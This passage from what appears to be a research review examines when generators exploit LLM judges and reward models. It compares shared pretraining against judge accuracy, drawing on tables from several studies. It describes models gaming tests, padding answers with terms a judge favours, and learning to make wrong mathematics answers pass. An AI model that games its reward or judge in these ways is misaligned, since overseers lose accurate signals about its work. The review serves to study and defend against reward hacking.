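Two later studies found related problems, but neither compared shared histories with separate ones. *COBALT* (2026) gave models false test results while they wrote code, and even the latest models it tested gamed the tests in a considerable number of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's score. One new prompt put a fixed introduction full of terms the judge favoured before every explanation, which raised the score without adding anything of substance.

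### Shared pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining of judges while keeping their accuracy almost constant. The judges were reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained each copy five times on the same human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

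All 25 did about equally well on new examples of the kind they had trained on. For the largest size, with 3 billion weights, average accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries and had the others score its choice:

| Who scored the summary | Average score |
|---|---|
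| Any reward model, for a random summary | 0.67 |
| The reward model that chose it | 2.88 |
| Others with the same pretraining | 2.63 |
| Others with different pretraining | 2.35 |

The reward model used to choose the summary scored it 2.21 higher than a random summary. The improvement was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the difference is probably due to errors from the shared pretraining.

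Averaging five reward models reduced the problem, especially when their pretraining differed. Summaries chosen by five models with different pretraining beat the generator's ordinary summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors. But PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, also favoured the summaries chosen by models with different pretraining on this task.

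Some errors survived in both kinds of ensemble. After training against five reward models with different pretraining, a chatbot gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long, and a generator trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the answers far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the reward models can misjudge an answer in the same direction.

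Later studies suggest that shared errors can come from both pretraining and preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' biases to the language models they start from. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that base models' preferences differed at first but became similar after reward training. Choosing judges from different developers may therefore help less if the judges all learned from the same preference data.

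These results concern judges that resemble each other. They make it likely that a generator can exploit a judge with similar pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues didn't vary how closely the generator was related to the judge.

### Separate judges can fail too

A judge that shares no weights with the generator can still be exploited. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) found that frozen judges from several developers accepted responses with no real content, and that larger judges were often more vulnerable.

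Errors that a generator learns from its own verdicts can also mislead judges that were not used in its training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics answers, then had other models judge its wrong answers. The table uses the full test set. Its last column gives the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For Qwen3-4B, this is (90.6 − 65.1)/(100 − 65.1), or 73%.

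| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |

The model itself was the most affected judge, as expected if sharing matters. But the other judges didn't follow this pattern, since Gemma was affected more than either of the larger Qwen models. Much of what the generator learned was apparently a general way of making wrong answers look right.

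Training against Llama-3.1-8B left the judge's acceptance rate 40 points above the true accuracy, compared with 74 points when the model judged itself. But Llama was stricter from the start, so its different model family may not explain the improvement. When Llama judged its own answers, it also accepted only 13% of the wrong ones before training, and self-judging inflated its acceptance rate less than Qwen's.

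Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than changing the judge. When Qwen3-4B had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, it accepted 71.9%. In both cases, the judge had the same weights and could see the generator's answer. When the researchers had the judge solve each problem without seeing the generator's answer, and used the comparison between the two answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but training still didn't make the generator more accurate.

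This remedy may work less well in practice than it did in the experiment. The generator had to answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so it was unlikely to repeat the generator's mistakes. A model that has already given its best answer has no such advantage when it solves the problem again. On programming problems, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

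### Relatedness or accuracy?

A stronger judge may resist exploitation better whether or not it is related to the generator. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on number puzzles with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. With three of four judging prompts, the generator learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as with a program that checked the arithmetic.

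GPT-4o was harder to exploit and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Simonds and colleagues used it to judge a different Qwen-based model on integration problems, and that model's score on an MIT qualifying exam rose from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same exam, so a judge doesn't need to outperform the generator at solving problems to be useful. They think GPT-4o was harder to exploit because it is a stronger model. But it also came from a different developer and judged a different generator on a different task, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

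Much of the evidence on related judges confounds relatedness with accuracy. A developer who looks for an outside judge will usually pick a strong one, while a model that judges itself can't be stronger than the generator. If the outside judge is harder to exploit, its accuracy may be the whole reason. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that judges gave higher marks to similar models, but they used fixed answers and did not train a generator to exploit the judge.

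*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers a better comparison. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using frozen judges from several model families as the reward. The table shows results for the generator with half a billion weights. The last column gives the same measure as in the previous table, measured late in training.

| Judge | Same family as the generator | AUROC before training | Share of possible increase in wrong answers accepted |
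|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 0.74 | 98% |
| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.76 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.76 | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No | 0.83 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.84 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.84 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.89 | 37% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the judge from the same model family as the generator, was exploited least. A developer who ruled out judges from that family would have chosen Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B instead, and both accepted many more wrong answers by the end. The generator's accuracy stayed at 33% with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, but fell to 30% with Llama-3.1-8B and 21% with OLMo-2-7B.

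Accuracy explains much of the pattern. Across all 12 pairs of generator and judge that Wang tested, judges with a higher AUROC were generally harder to exploit (correlation −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Among judges of similar accuracy, the evidence on relatedness is mixed. The Llama judges were harder to exploit than the Qwen judges closest to them in accuracy, but the OLMo judges were not. If relatedness were the main problem, both unrelated families should have been harder to exploit. Each result comes from only two to four training runs on one kind of task, and the judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first.

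Matching judges on accuracy can also hide part of the effect. Wang measured AUROC on the generators' own answers, where a related judge may already score lower because it shares their mistakes. Comparing it with an unrelated judge of equal AUROC leaves out that disadvantage and tests only whether being related makes a judge easier to exploit during training. A cleaner experiment would match the judges on a third, unrelated model's answers, then train the same generator against each judge. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models would suit a similar test because they differed in pretraining but hardly in accuracy. A researcher could train one generator from each pretrained copy and check whether it exploits reward models from the same copy more easily than the others.
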